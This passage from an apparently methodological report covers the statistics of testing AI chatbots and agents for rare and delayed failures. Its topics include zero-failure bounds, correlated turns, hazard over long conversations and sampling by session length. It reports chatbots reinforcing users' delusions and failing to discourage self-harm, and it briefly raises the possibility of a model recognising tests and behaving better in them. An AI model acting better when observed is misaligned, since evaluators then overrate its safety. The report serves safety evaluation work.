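Making these conversations longer would barely increase the effective sample size. Each conversation is worth at most 1/r independent trials, or 3.3 here, so 50 conversations are worth at most 167 even if each runs to thousands of turns. Spreading the same 5,000 turns over 100 conversations of 50 turns would raise the effective sample size to 318, but it would not test anything past turn 50. A tester looking for late failures therefore needs many long conversations, which requires more turns in total.

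The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and testers should estimate the real value from their own data. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, measured how strongly each turn resembled the previous one in 202 conversations. The study grouped 66 measures by type, and the average correlation within a group ranged from 0.057 to 0.928. The most correlated measures were running totals, which by construction change little from one turn to the next, and their 11,639 pairs of turns were equivalent to only about 435 independent ones. Labels on individual replies may behave more like the measures of wording and structure, which had a correlation of about 0.5 and an effective sample about two-thirds smaller than the actual one.

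Treating turns as independent can produce false findings. Of 81 associations that Schessl found significant under that assumption, 34 were no longer significant after correction for dependence between turns. Of about 30 recent papers that reported turn-level statistics, 26 made no such correction. Schessl's 202 conversations came from only five German-speaking users, so the share of false findings may differ elsewhere. Conversations by the same user can also resemble one another, so the 202 conversations may provide much less evidence than 202 independent ones would.

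Test prompts can be correlated too, because developers often write many variations of a few templates. Kaur calculates that groups of 25 similar prompts with a correlation of only 0.1 reduce the effective sample to about 29% of the actual number of prompts. Simulated users built from a few personas could have the same problem. An expert who tries 100 attacks, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one trial by Kaur's count. A second trial requires starting over with a different person or random seed.

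For tests without failures, dividing by the design effect is only a rule of thumb, as Kaur also points out. Under the beta-binomial model, which gives each conversation its own failure rate, the bound in the 50-conversation example is about 0.6%. That is a third of the 1.8% above but ten times the figure for independent turns. A tester can also avoid adjusting for correlation between turns by counting each conversation as one trial. If 50 conversations contain no failures, the tester can then say with 95% confidence that no more than about 6% of such conversations contain one.

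### How much a clean result proves

The zero-failure bound shows which failure rates are consistent with a clean result, but a developer also wants to know how much that result should raise its confidence that the model is safe. Kaur measures this by comparing two possible failure rates. Suppose a rate of 1 in 1,000 would be unacceptable and half that rate acceptable. A test the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would find no failures 59% of the time at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one.

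Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. A ratio of 1 would mean that the result was no evidence. A developer who initially thought the two rates equally likely should reduce the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 44% after a test that found nothing wrong.

The next table again compares a failure rate with a rate half as high. It lists how many independent trials, all without a failure, are needed to reduce the odds of the higher rate by various factors.

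| Higher rate | Odds halved | Odds cut tenfold | Odds cut a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

How far the odds should fall depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, it needs to cut the odds a hundredfold. AdvBench is large enough to cut the odds more than tenfold for a failure rate of 1 in 100, so Kaur rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. But with at most 100,000 independent trials, a developer cannot halve the odds for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. For failures that rare, Kaur recommends looking for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

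This boundary depends on Kaur's assumptions. Comparing the higher rate with one near zero, instead of one half as high, would lower the boundary to about 0.7 in 100,000. The assumed limit of 100,000 trials matters more. A developer could probably run more than that if each trial were a single prompt, but far fewer if each were a 500-turn conversation, so the boundary for long conversations is likely at a higher failure rate.

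A test that better distinguishes safe from unsafe models can move the boundary much further than extra trials can. Kaur imagines a team of attackers that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would cut the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold, as much as about 4,400 prompts in a benchmark with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If the team succeeded against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, five failed campaigns would provide slightly less evidence than one did before. The numbers are invented, but they show why a high attack success rate isn't enough to make a test informative.

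To use this method, a developer needs to know how often the test catches a model that has the problem. Kaur suggests running the test on a reference model known to have the problem, which for delusional spirals could be an older chatbot that has produced them. The developer also has to estimate how often the test raises an alarm about acceptable models, which is harder. If the new model recognises tests and behaves better in them than the reference model did, the developer will overestimate how strongly a clean result shows that the new model lacks the problem.

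### Forecasting failures that the test did not find

A test can also reveal how close the model came to failing. A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so the same message may produce a harmless reply 999 times and a harmful one on the next attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to predict failures among many more queries than they test. Their method has five steps:

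1. For each test query, estimate the elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model's reply shows the harmful behaviour. The most direct way is to generate many replies and count the harmful ones.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as the query becomes more dangerous.
3. Rank the queries and keep the ten with the highest scores.
4. Fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with unusually high values, predicts a nearly straight line for a broad class of distributions.
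5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score back to a probability.

Suppose the most dangerous 1% of test queries each have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least a 1 in 1,000 chance. If the line continues, the worst query among 10,000 should have about a 1 in 180 chance. The worst among 100,000 should have about a 1 in 50 chance, although nobody has tested a query that dangerous.

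Jones and colleagues mainly tried this on Claude models, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, they measured the probability that the model assigned to one particular harmful answer, which takes less computation than generating many replies. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

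Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. They made up 34% of the forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

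The researchers also forecast how many queries would exceed a chosen level of danger, and were off by a factor of six to seven on average. Their forecasts of the chance that at least one reply after release would contain the harmful answer were off by a factor of about 20 when they started from 1,000 queries. In a smaller experiment, they did generate 100 to 500 replies per query, and their forecasts of the worst query were off by a factor of only about 1.5.

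These errors are large, but a zero-failure bound does not use near misses. A developer that had tested 1,000 queries without a failure could use the method to estimate whether one was likely at 100,000. Forecasts for much larger numbers are less certain because the researchers checked them against at most a few hundred thousand queries. Each forecast also rests on only ten scores, so a slightly different set of test queries could change it considerably.

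Generating thousands of replies to every query takes a lot of compute, but checking only one reply can miss harmful answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 313 harmful requests, none of them disguised to get around the model's safeguards. When the model gave its single most likely reply to each, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, 74% had produced at least one.

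They then used importance sampling, which needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies to estimate these probabilities. They altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, generated replies from that version, and corrected for the alteration. If a harmful reply was 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version as from the original, it counted as one-thousandth of a failure. The method could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. It requires access to the model's internals, which developers have but most outside testers do not.

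Small changes in a request's wording had large effects on the risk of a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a 1 in a million chance of giving a harmful answer, but for a rewording with much the same meaning, the chance was 19%. Ten thousand replies to one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the risk from the next wording a user types. Angell and colleagues did better by estimating the risk for thousands of reworded requests. Their results for 30% of these predicted the worst cases among the rest fairly well.

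*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the model's replies, so outside testers can use it. The method generates random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme replies, makes new prompts similar to them, and repeats. If a tenth of the prompts pass at each stage, a reply that appears only after three stages has a probability of about 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 prompts, the researchers estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce excessively long replies. They had to define a precise artificial distribution of prompts, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often such replies occur in real use.

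### Why these forecasts do not extend to long conversations

All of these methods extrapolate from a few short queries to many, not from short conversations to long ones. Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as those users will send after release, but a set of single prompts contains nothing like a query at turn 500. If the model's safeguards weaken over a long conversation, as OpenAI has said they can, evaluators can't estimate by how much from the ten most dangerous one-turn prompts.

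The zero-failure bound has the same limitation. Kaur shows that a test with no failures sets no upper limit on the failure rate after release unless some assumption links the test to real use, because the failures may be concentrated in inputs that the test rarely or never includes. According to Wu, Sima and Szpankowski's *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, the number of tests a developer needs to guarantee several kinds of use at once depends on how much those uses differ.

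Angell and colleagues tested only single questions, but they suggest extending their method to conversations by having another model play the user. The correction for the unsafe version would then be the product of one ratio per turn. Over hundreds of turns, a few conversations could get nearly all the weight, making the estimate unreliable.

A developer could instead apply the method of Jones and colleagues to long conversations. It would stop a simulated conversation at turn 500, generate the next reply several hundred times, and count the harmful ones. This would reveal small risks that a single reply would probably miss, with much less computation than running several hundred new conversations. But all of those replies would share one history, so the developer would still need many separate conversations. Jones and colleagues used at least 100 queries for each forecast, which here would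 mean 100 conversations of 500 turns. The result would apply only to the reply at turn 500, and each of the 499 earlier replies could also fail.

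## How long each trial must run to show a delayed failure

To estimate the risk in conversations longer than those tested, a tester needs to know how the hazard changes as a conversation goes on. The hazard is the probability that a conversation with no failure so far will have its first one in the next unit of use, which can be a message, a turn, an hour or a day.

Cumulative risk is the probability that a failure has happened by a given point. If the hazard is 1% per turn, the chance of getting through two turns without a failure is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%, so the cumulative risk is 1.99%. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, give the general formula for conversations with a chatbot:

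S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

h(1) is the hazard at turn 1, and S(t) is the share of conversations with no failures after turn t. The cumulative risk, 1 − S(t), is close to the sum of the hazards when they are small.

### Three shapes of hazard

Suppose a developer tests 20-message conversations (10 turns) and finds that 0.01% fail. Some users will have conversations of 400 messages (200 turns). The share of those that fail depends on how the chance of failure at each turn, given no earlier failure, changes as a conversation gets longer.

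If the hazard is constant, every message adds the same risk, about 1 in 200,000. A conversation with 20 times as many messages has about 20 times the risk, or 0.2%.

If the hazard rises in proportion to length, it is 20 times as high at message 400 as at message 20. A 400-message conversation also has 20 times as many messages as a 20-message one, so its hazards add up to about 400 times as much, or 4%. The cumulative risk is slightly lower, at 3.9%, because a conversation can have only one first failure.

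The hazard could also be zero until some threshold. If failures begin only after message 200, no number of 20-message tests will find one. The table is based on an assumed hazard of 1 in 10,000 per message after that point.

| Hazard | Failed by message 20 | Failed by message 400 | 20-message tests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | 400-message tests for the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
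| Constant | 0.01% | 0.2% | 30,000 | 1,500 |
| Rising in proportion to length | 0.01% | 3.9% | 30,000 | 75 |
| Zero until message 200 | 0% | 2% | No number is enough | 150 |

Short tests can't easily distinguish a constant hazard from a rising one. In 20-message conversations, half of the failures would occur in the first ten messages if the hazard were constant, and a quarter would if it rose in proportion to the conversation's length. A tester would need about 25 failures to tell these patterns apart with reasonable confidence, which would take about 250,000 conversations. Even then, the tester would have to assume the pattern continued for another 380 messages.

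### When total use is a sound measure

Developers can simply report the total number of messages or hours in their tests if the hazard is constant. In the example, 30,000 conversations of 20 messages and 1,500 conversations of 400 messages each total 600,000 messages and give a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

With the rising hazard, 75 long conversations give the same chance of showing a failure with 30,000 messages, a twentieth of what the short tests need. With the threshold, the long tests need 60,000 messages, and the short tests would not show the failure however many messages they used. The hazard can also fall over time. If most failures happen in the first few messages, the rest of a long conversation adds little, so the developer would learn more from many short ones.

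Similarly, 300 hours of testing could mean one conversation as long as Allan Brooks's or 600 conversations of half an hour each. A developer should therefore report how many conversations reached each length. Suppose only 60 of 1,000 test conversations continue past message 200. If all 60 reach message 400 without a failure, the zero-failure bound for that stretch is 5%, no matter how many shorter conversations had no failures. E1 avoids this problem for drugs by setting separate numbers of patients for six months and for a year, instead of a total number of patient-years.

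### Trials that stop before a failure

A conversation that hasn't failed when the test ends might have failed later. Statisticians call such a trial censored, meaning the tester knows only that the time to failure is longer than the test. Li and colleagues followed each conversation for at most eight turns, so a conversation without a failure by turn eight counts as censored rather than safe.

A survival curve shows the share of trials still free of failures at each point, and it can make use of unfinished trials. The standard method, named after the statisticians Kaplan and Meier, updates the curve whenever a failure occurs, counting only the trials still running. For example, a tester might start 100 conversations:

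1. Two conversations fail at turn 20, leaving 98% free of failures.
2. Another 38 stop at turn 50 without failing, perhaps because the tester needed the computers for something else. The curve stays at 98%, but only 60 conversations are still running.
3. Three of those 60 fail at turn 80, so 95% of them get through. The curve falls to 0.98 × 0.95, or 93.1%.

The estimated risk by turn 80 is therefore 6.9%. Dividing the five failures by all 100 conversations gives 5%, which is too low because it counts the 38 conversations stopped at turn 50 as if they had reached turn 80 without failing. Excluding those 38 gives 8.1%, which is too high because it leaves out their 50 turns without a failure.

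The method assumes that the conversations that stopped would have failed at the same rate as those that continued. This is reasonable if the tester chose the stopping points in advance, but doubtful for real chat logs, where users decide when to stop. If contented users leave early and troubled ones keep typing, the curve will overstate the risk that the contented users would have faced by staying. A survival curve also can't show what happens beyond the length of the longest trial.

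### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, traces the failure to a software rounding error that grew the longer the system ran.

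The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second from when it was switched on. To predict where a missile would appear next, it had to convert that count into a form it could store only to a limited precision. The resulting error grew in proportion to running time and shifted the area of sky the radar searched.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the search area (metres) |
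|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot could still track a Scud when the shift was small, but after about 20 hours the shift reached 50% of the search area and the system could no longer track the missile. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. The Army had designed the system to move often and to operate for only a few hours in one place, and did not expect anyone to run it for so long.

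On 11 February, the Army office responsible for the Patriot received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. Officials thought the Israelis' use was unusual and did not do the simple arithmetic that would have shown when the system would stop tracking targets. On 21 February, they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

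An eight-hour test that recorded only whether the Patriot tracked its target could have been repeated many times without finding the problem. Measuring the shift would have revealed it within the first few hours. Testers of AI models can also look for gradual changes that come before a failure, such as a chatbot expressing more and more confidence in a user's theory. But the Patriot's error followed an exact rule, so eight hours of data were enough to predict the 20-hour limit. Nobody knows of such a rule for chatbots, so testers can't safely extrapolate in the same way.

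### Hazards measured in language models

Experiments on language models have found several shapes of hazard. Li and colleagues asked nine models questions from a set of 700, then challenged each correct answer up to eight times, for example by claiming that experts disagreed. They counted a model's first incorrect answer as the failure. An abrupt change in content from one user message to the next sharply raised the hazard. But the hazard was lower in conversations whose content had changed a lot in total, and the researchers suggest this is because the models adapt. It may also be because a large total change takes several turns to build up, and by then the conversations most likely to fail have already failed.

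*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) tested eight models on a version of the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment on self-control. At each of 20 steps, the model could take one marshmallow and end the run, or wait and receive two at the end. Of the 84,540 runs, about one in six ended early, and about 6% ended at the first step.

The timing of failures depended on the model. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly flat hazard. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 tended to fail early, so a short test would catch many of their failures. Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral Small failed early and then again more often towards the end, which a five-step test would miss. These are older or smaller models, and the failure tested, eating an imaginary marshmallow, is harmless, so the results are weak evidence of how often current chatbots fail.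 But they show that a developer shouldn't assume a new model's hazard has the same shape as another model's.

Telling a model to act as a child rather than an adult also raised the odds of failure at each step nearly ninefold. When researchers combine such different conditions in one curve, the hazard can appear to fall even if it is constant in every conversation. Suppose half of all conversations have a hazard of 10% per turn and the other half 0.1%. The combined hazard is about 5% at the first turn, 1.2% after 20 turns and 0.15% after 50, because the high-hazard conversations tend to fail first, leaving mostly low-hazard ones. Drug researchers face the same problem when the most susceptible patients drop out early.

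In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that agents have a constant hazard, or chance of failing, for each minute that a task would take a human. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord later concluded from further data that the hazard falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that a curve fitted across different tasks cannot separate a falling hazard within each task from differences between the tasks, whereas repeated runs of the same task can. For chatbots, this would mean running many conversations from the same starting point with the same kind of simulated user, and recording when each one fails.

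### What real chat logs show about timing

The chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied are the most detailed source on how delusional conversations unfold. The researchers collected the logs through a survey and a support group, and journalists referred some of the 19 participants. They drew up a list of 28 behaviours, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient or a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and had the language model Gemini 3 Flash label every message.

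People checked 560 of Gemini's labels and agreed with 78% of them. Most of the disagreements were false alarms. Gemini had marked a behaviour as present in 299 cases, and the human majority rejected 116 of them. The study's counts of most behaviours are therefore probably too high, although two researchers checked every message labelled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts.

The researchers found that conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message, comparing messages at the same relative position in their conversations, such as halfway through. This method can't show that romantic messages prolong conversations, because the number of messages left at a given relative position depends only on the conversation's total length. At the halfway point, a 400-message conversation has 200 messages left and a 20-message conversation has ten. The result therefore shows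 only that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. It also doesn't give the hazard at each turn, which a tester would need to decide how long to run a test.

In the logs, very long conversations can come early in a person's use of a chatbot. The longest had 5,067 messages and fell within the first 2% of its user's recorded history. Of the 14 people whose logs contained more than one conversation, five had their longest within the first 15% of their recorded history. Some people therefore did not work up to long conversations gradually, although the logs may omit some of their earlier use.

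The researchers excluded logs without signs of delusions and had no comparison group of unharmed users, so nobody can calculate from these logs what share of conversations go wrong by a given length. Two of the 19 participants also supplied nearly half of the messages, so the overall figures depend heavily on those two people.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same set of messages to estimate how long one delusional message affects later ones. A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot at first, but this effect halved within about half a turn. The chatbot's own delusional messages had a weaker initial effect on its later replies, but that effect took about 2.5 turns to halve. New delusional messages often arrived before the effects of earlier ones had faded, so the effects accumulated. Once the chatbot's influence on itself was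 high, it tended to stay high for up to 17 replies.

A five-turn test would be too short to show this build-up. A test that ends at the first failure would also not show whether the chatbot recovers or continues to support the delusion. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing how well chatbots recover after a harmful reply.

### Why distress may lengthen conversations

Distress can lengthen conversations. Someone in a manic episode sleeps less and has more hours to type. A lonely or frightened person may keep returning for company or reassurance. Losing a job could both cause distress and free up time for long chats.

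To test whether the chatbot also affects the user, Mehta and colleagues compared a statistical model in which the two influenced each other with one in which the chatbot only echoed the user. The first fitted the logs much better, so the chatbot's messages helped to predict what the user would write next. This is evidence that the chatbot affected the user, but not proof. If a person's illness was getting worse for other reasons, the chatbot might have responded to hints of this before the user wrote anything that was labelled delusional. Radio and television have also long supplied the content of people's delusions without necessarily causing them.

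The average hazard can rise during long conversations even if each user's hazard stays constant, because the mix of users changes. Suppose 2% of users are in distress, and their conversations have ten times the hazard of everyone else's. If distressed users make up half of those still talking after message 200, the average hazard will be nearly five times as high there as at the start. A developer might wrongly conclude that the model's safeguards weaken over time, when a ten-message test with distressed users would have shown the same hazard that those users face after message 200.

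Testers can separate the two explanations by keeping the user's words the same and changing only how much of the earlier conversation the model receives. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) did this with messages from the chat logs and found that models failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time when they received 350 more of the preceding messages, compared with 30.0% without them. The user's distress at that moment was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. But the experiment measures only the model's next reply, so it can't show whether a longer conversation would have made the user more distressed.

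### What testers can and cannot speed up

If a simulated user and a chatbot needed 20 seconds per turn, they could complete as many exchanges in about 28 hours as Brooks had in three weeks. More computers would let a developer run many such conversations at once, but would not make any one of them much faster, because each message depends on the reply before it. Testers can also run months' worth of separate sessions back to back to see what a memory feature carries over, if they change the dates the model receives.

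With real people, recruiting more participants does not make up for a shorter study. Following 1,000 people for one day each gives 1,000 person-days of data but no information about day 21. Longer daily sessions wouldn't solve this, because they change the daily dose. Fitting 90 days of one-hour chats into a week would mean talking for about 13 hours a day, which could itself reduce people's sleep and contact with others.

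Researchers may be able to find early signs of harm. Morrin suggests asking people after a short conversation how certain they are of a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, how agitated they feel and how much they want to continue. Morrin also suggests checking how they sleep that night. Such a study could produce results within days. But researchers would first have to follow people long enough to learn whether these signs predict serious harm, since a person might feel very certain after one conversation and forget about it within a week.

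The chat logs don't show how long that follow-up should be. For the 11 people whose messages had dates, the time from first to last message ranged from 346 to 1,006 days, but these spans include ordinary use before any problem began. Morrin proposes that clinicians invite patients to donate their transcripts and let researchers link them to health records. Researchers could then count, for example, the days of use before a hospital admission. They would still need records from similar users who stayed well to calculate the hazard.

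## How much long and heavy use there is, and how much of it tests cover

If a chatbot's failures begin after turn 200, the harm they do depends on how many people have conversations that long. Developers can check this in their own records, but outsiders rely on the figures companies choose to publish, which are much more detailed for coding agents than for chatbots.

### Turns, actions and hours in Claude Code

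Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the length of turns in Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software. A turn lasts from when Claude starts work on a user's message until it stops. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, about 60 times the median. It fell somewhat after mid-January, possibly because the number of users doubled within weeks and new users brought different tasks.

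Nearly every percentile of turn length below the 99th stayed about the same during those months. A developer who tracked only the median, or even the 95th percentile, would not have noticed that the longest turns were nearly doubling.

The longest runs have probably grown since then. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new model took 30 hours to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that lets a computer check every step. That is 40 times as long as the January figure, although the project may have included many turns.

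Turns are a poor unit for comparing agents with chatbots. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, and the typical session had about four turns. But each user message led to about ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command, and sometimes to more than 100. A four-turn session could include about 40 actions, so testers should measure an agent's runs in actions or hours.

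The same study reports that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week. A minority with very long hours could have pulled this average well above what most people do. Someone who kept up that pace for the study's seven months would have used the agent for about 600 hours. The sample contains only 1.7 sessions per person, so it is weak evidence of how one person's use changes over that time. It also leaves out runs started by a program with no person taking part, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. Those may include some of the longest unattended runs.

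Experienced users also behave differently. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced group also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. A typical message from a novice at the task set off about five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert set off 12 actions and 3,200 words. Simulating a cautious novice for longer will therefore not reproduce what a heavy user does.

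### Conversations with chatbots

Much less is public about chatbots. ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users sent about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or roughly 26 each, according to the research paper behind OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. One user, Allan Brooks, sent about 1,700 a week, 65 times the average. If one user in 1,000 sent as many messages as Brooks, those users would send about 6.5% of all messages.

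Outsiders would need the distribution as well as the average to find out how many people come close to that. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, has charts of ChatGPT messages by topic, country, age group and subscription plan, but they don't show how long conversations run or what share of messages the heaviest users send.

Researchers have released large collections of real conversations, but most of the conversations are short. LMSYS-Chat-1M (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) has a million conversations averaging about two turns each. WildChat (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) has a million conversations with ChatGPT, with about 2.5 million turns in total. Both collections come from free websites that recorded conversations for research. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night for months would probably use an ordinary app instead, so the collections are likely to under-represent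 the heaviest users.

The logs that Moore and colleagues collected from 19 people who reported harm are at the other extreme. They contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, so the shorter half of the conversations can contain at most about 33,000 messages. The longer half therefore contains more than 91% of the messages, which makes the median a very misleading guide to where most of the talking happened.

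### Why random sampling misses long sessions

Suppose that 99 of every 100 sessions have four turns and the remaining one has 400. The short sessions contain 396 turns in total and the long one contains 400, so 1% of sessions hold half of all turns. More generally, if a share q of sessions are k times as long as the rest, their share of all turns is:

qk / (qk + 1 − q)

A tester who draws 500 of these sessions at random will get about five long ones. If none of the 500 fails, the zero-failure bound is 0.6% for all sessions but 45% for long sessions, because only five were tested. The developer could correctly report that fewer than 1 in 100 sessions fail, even if nearly half of the long ones do.

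Drawing turns at random instead favors long sessions. In the example, half of the turns would come from long sessions, because a 400-turn session is 100 times as likely to be drawn from as a four-turn one. Statisticians call this length-biased sampling. It also happens when a tester samples the conversations in progress at a given moment, since long conversations take up more of the day.

To study agents that other companies had built on its models, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are individual actions such as running code or sending a message. It acknowledges that this sample over-represents agents that make many calls in a row. The usual correction is to weight each call by one divided by the number of calls in its session, but Anthropic could not do this because it has no reliable way to tell which calls belong to the same session.

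Only 0.8% of the sampled actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If every action had the same independent chance of being irreversible, 55% of runs with 100 actions would include at least one. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the true share could be much lower, but it cannot be estimated from this sample.

A sample of sessions shows how often a session goes wrong, to within sampling error, while a sample of turns shows what the model does for most of the time people spend with it. OpenAI's charts come from a sample of messages, so a person who sends 1,000 messages a month counts 100 times as much as one who sends ten.

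### Sampling by length band

To learn about both short and long sessions, a developer can sort them into bands by length, sample each band separately, and weight the results by how common each band is. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 test sessions. The developer takes each band's share of sessions from usage records for the previous model.

| Length of session | Share of sessions | Average turns | Share of all turns | Sessions if sampled at random | Sessions if sampled by band | Failures in the banded sample |
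|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 turns | 90% | 4 | 35% | 900 | 400 | 2 (0.5%) |
| 11 to 100 turns | 9% | 30 | 26% | 90 | 300 | 6 (2%) |
| Over 100 turns | 1% | 400 | 39% | 10 | 300 | 30 (10%) |

The banded sample has 38 failures in 1,000 sessions, or 3.8%. This is far too high as an estimate for real use, because the developer deliberately ran many long sessions. Weighting corrects it:

0.90 × 0.5% + 0.09 × 2% + 0.01 × 10% = 0.73%

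A random sample would have produced a similar overall figure, but it would have included only about ten long sessions. If 10% of long sessions fail, there is a 35% chance that none of those ten would. With 300 long sessions, the developer can estimate the failure rate for that band at 10%, plus or minus 3.4 percentage points.

The banded sample gives a slightly less precise overall estimate than the random one, with a margin of about 0.64 percentage points instead of 0.53. Its larger drawback is computation, since it needs about 131,000 turns and the random sample needs about 10,000. Running 100 long sessions instead of 300 would reduce the banded total to about 51,000 turns but widen the margin for the long band to about six percentage points.

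Nobody has usage records for a model that has not been released, and the previous model's records may be out of date. For example, Claude Code's longest turns nearly doubled in length in about three months. But the usage weights don't have to be exact. If long sessions made up 2% of the total instead of 1%, and the share of short sessions fell by one percentage point, the overall failure rate in the example would rise only from 0.73% to 0.83%. For people who have long sessions, an error in the failure rate for those sessions would matter more than an error in the weights.

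A developer could sample users the same way, sorting them by hours per week, with a separate band for the top 1%, and sampling each group. Sampling sessions alone won't identify every heavy user, because someone can have 30 short chats a day and no long sessions. A higher failure rate among long sessions would still not show that length caused the failures, because the bands contain different kinds of people.

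### How long published tests are

Most published tests would fall in the shortest band of the example. The last column of the table below compares each test's length with the logs of the 19 harmed users. For example, the first five turns of the 4,761 conversations in those logs can contain at most 47,610 messages, so at least 87% of the messages came after the fifth turn.

| Test | Length of each trial | Who the user is | Messages in the harmed users' logs that came later |
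|---|---|---|---|
| Single-prompt tests, which Salmani and Lewis describe as common | 1 turn | Someone making a harmful request | At least 97% |
| Newer methods, according to Morrin | 5 turns | Varies | At least 87% |
| Li and colleagues' consistency test | Up to 8 turns | Someone who disputes correct answers | At least 81% |
| Scenarios that Morrin describes | 12 turns | Someone whose messages grow more worrying | At least 76% |
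| DelusionEval | One reply, with up to 350 extra earlier messages | Real people who reported harm | Does not apply |

DelusionEval is the exception because it reuses real conversations, which gives the tested model a long and realistic history with little effort. But that history came from other chatbots, so it may differ from the conversation the tested model would have produced.

Agent tests can also run longer than their turn counts suggest. But even Bogdanov and colleagues' marshmallow test has only 20 steps, half the roughly 40 actions in a typical Claude Code session.

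One turn is the right length for testing a harmful request that people usually make in their first message, and it lets a tester run many more trials. Short tests become a problem when a developer uses the results to judge use that lasts for hours.

### What developers report about their own tests

Developers publish a system card describing how they tested each major model. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, in September. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days later. Both companies have since released successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

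For its multi-turn tests, Anthropic has experts describe a user's personality, aims and tactics, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays that user. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. The description of this method doesn't include the number of turns, so readers can't tell whether a conversation has five or 100.

Some topics also have few test conversations. A new test of influence operations, such as creating networks of fake citizens, has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. Conversations from the same scenario are probably similar. If the correlation between them were 0.3, the 160 conversations would provide only about as much information as 43 independent ones.

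The test on suicide and self-harm appears to have been a similar size. Without the standing instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 60% of multi-turn conversations, with a margin of 14 percentage points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the test was equivalent to about 47 independent conversations. The earlier Claude Fable 5 had a perfect score on this test with the app's instructions, but a perfect score on a test of that size would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 6%.

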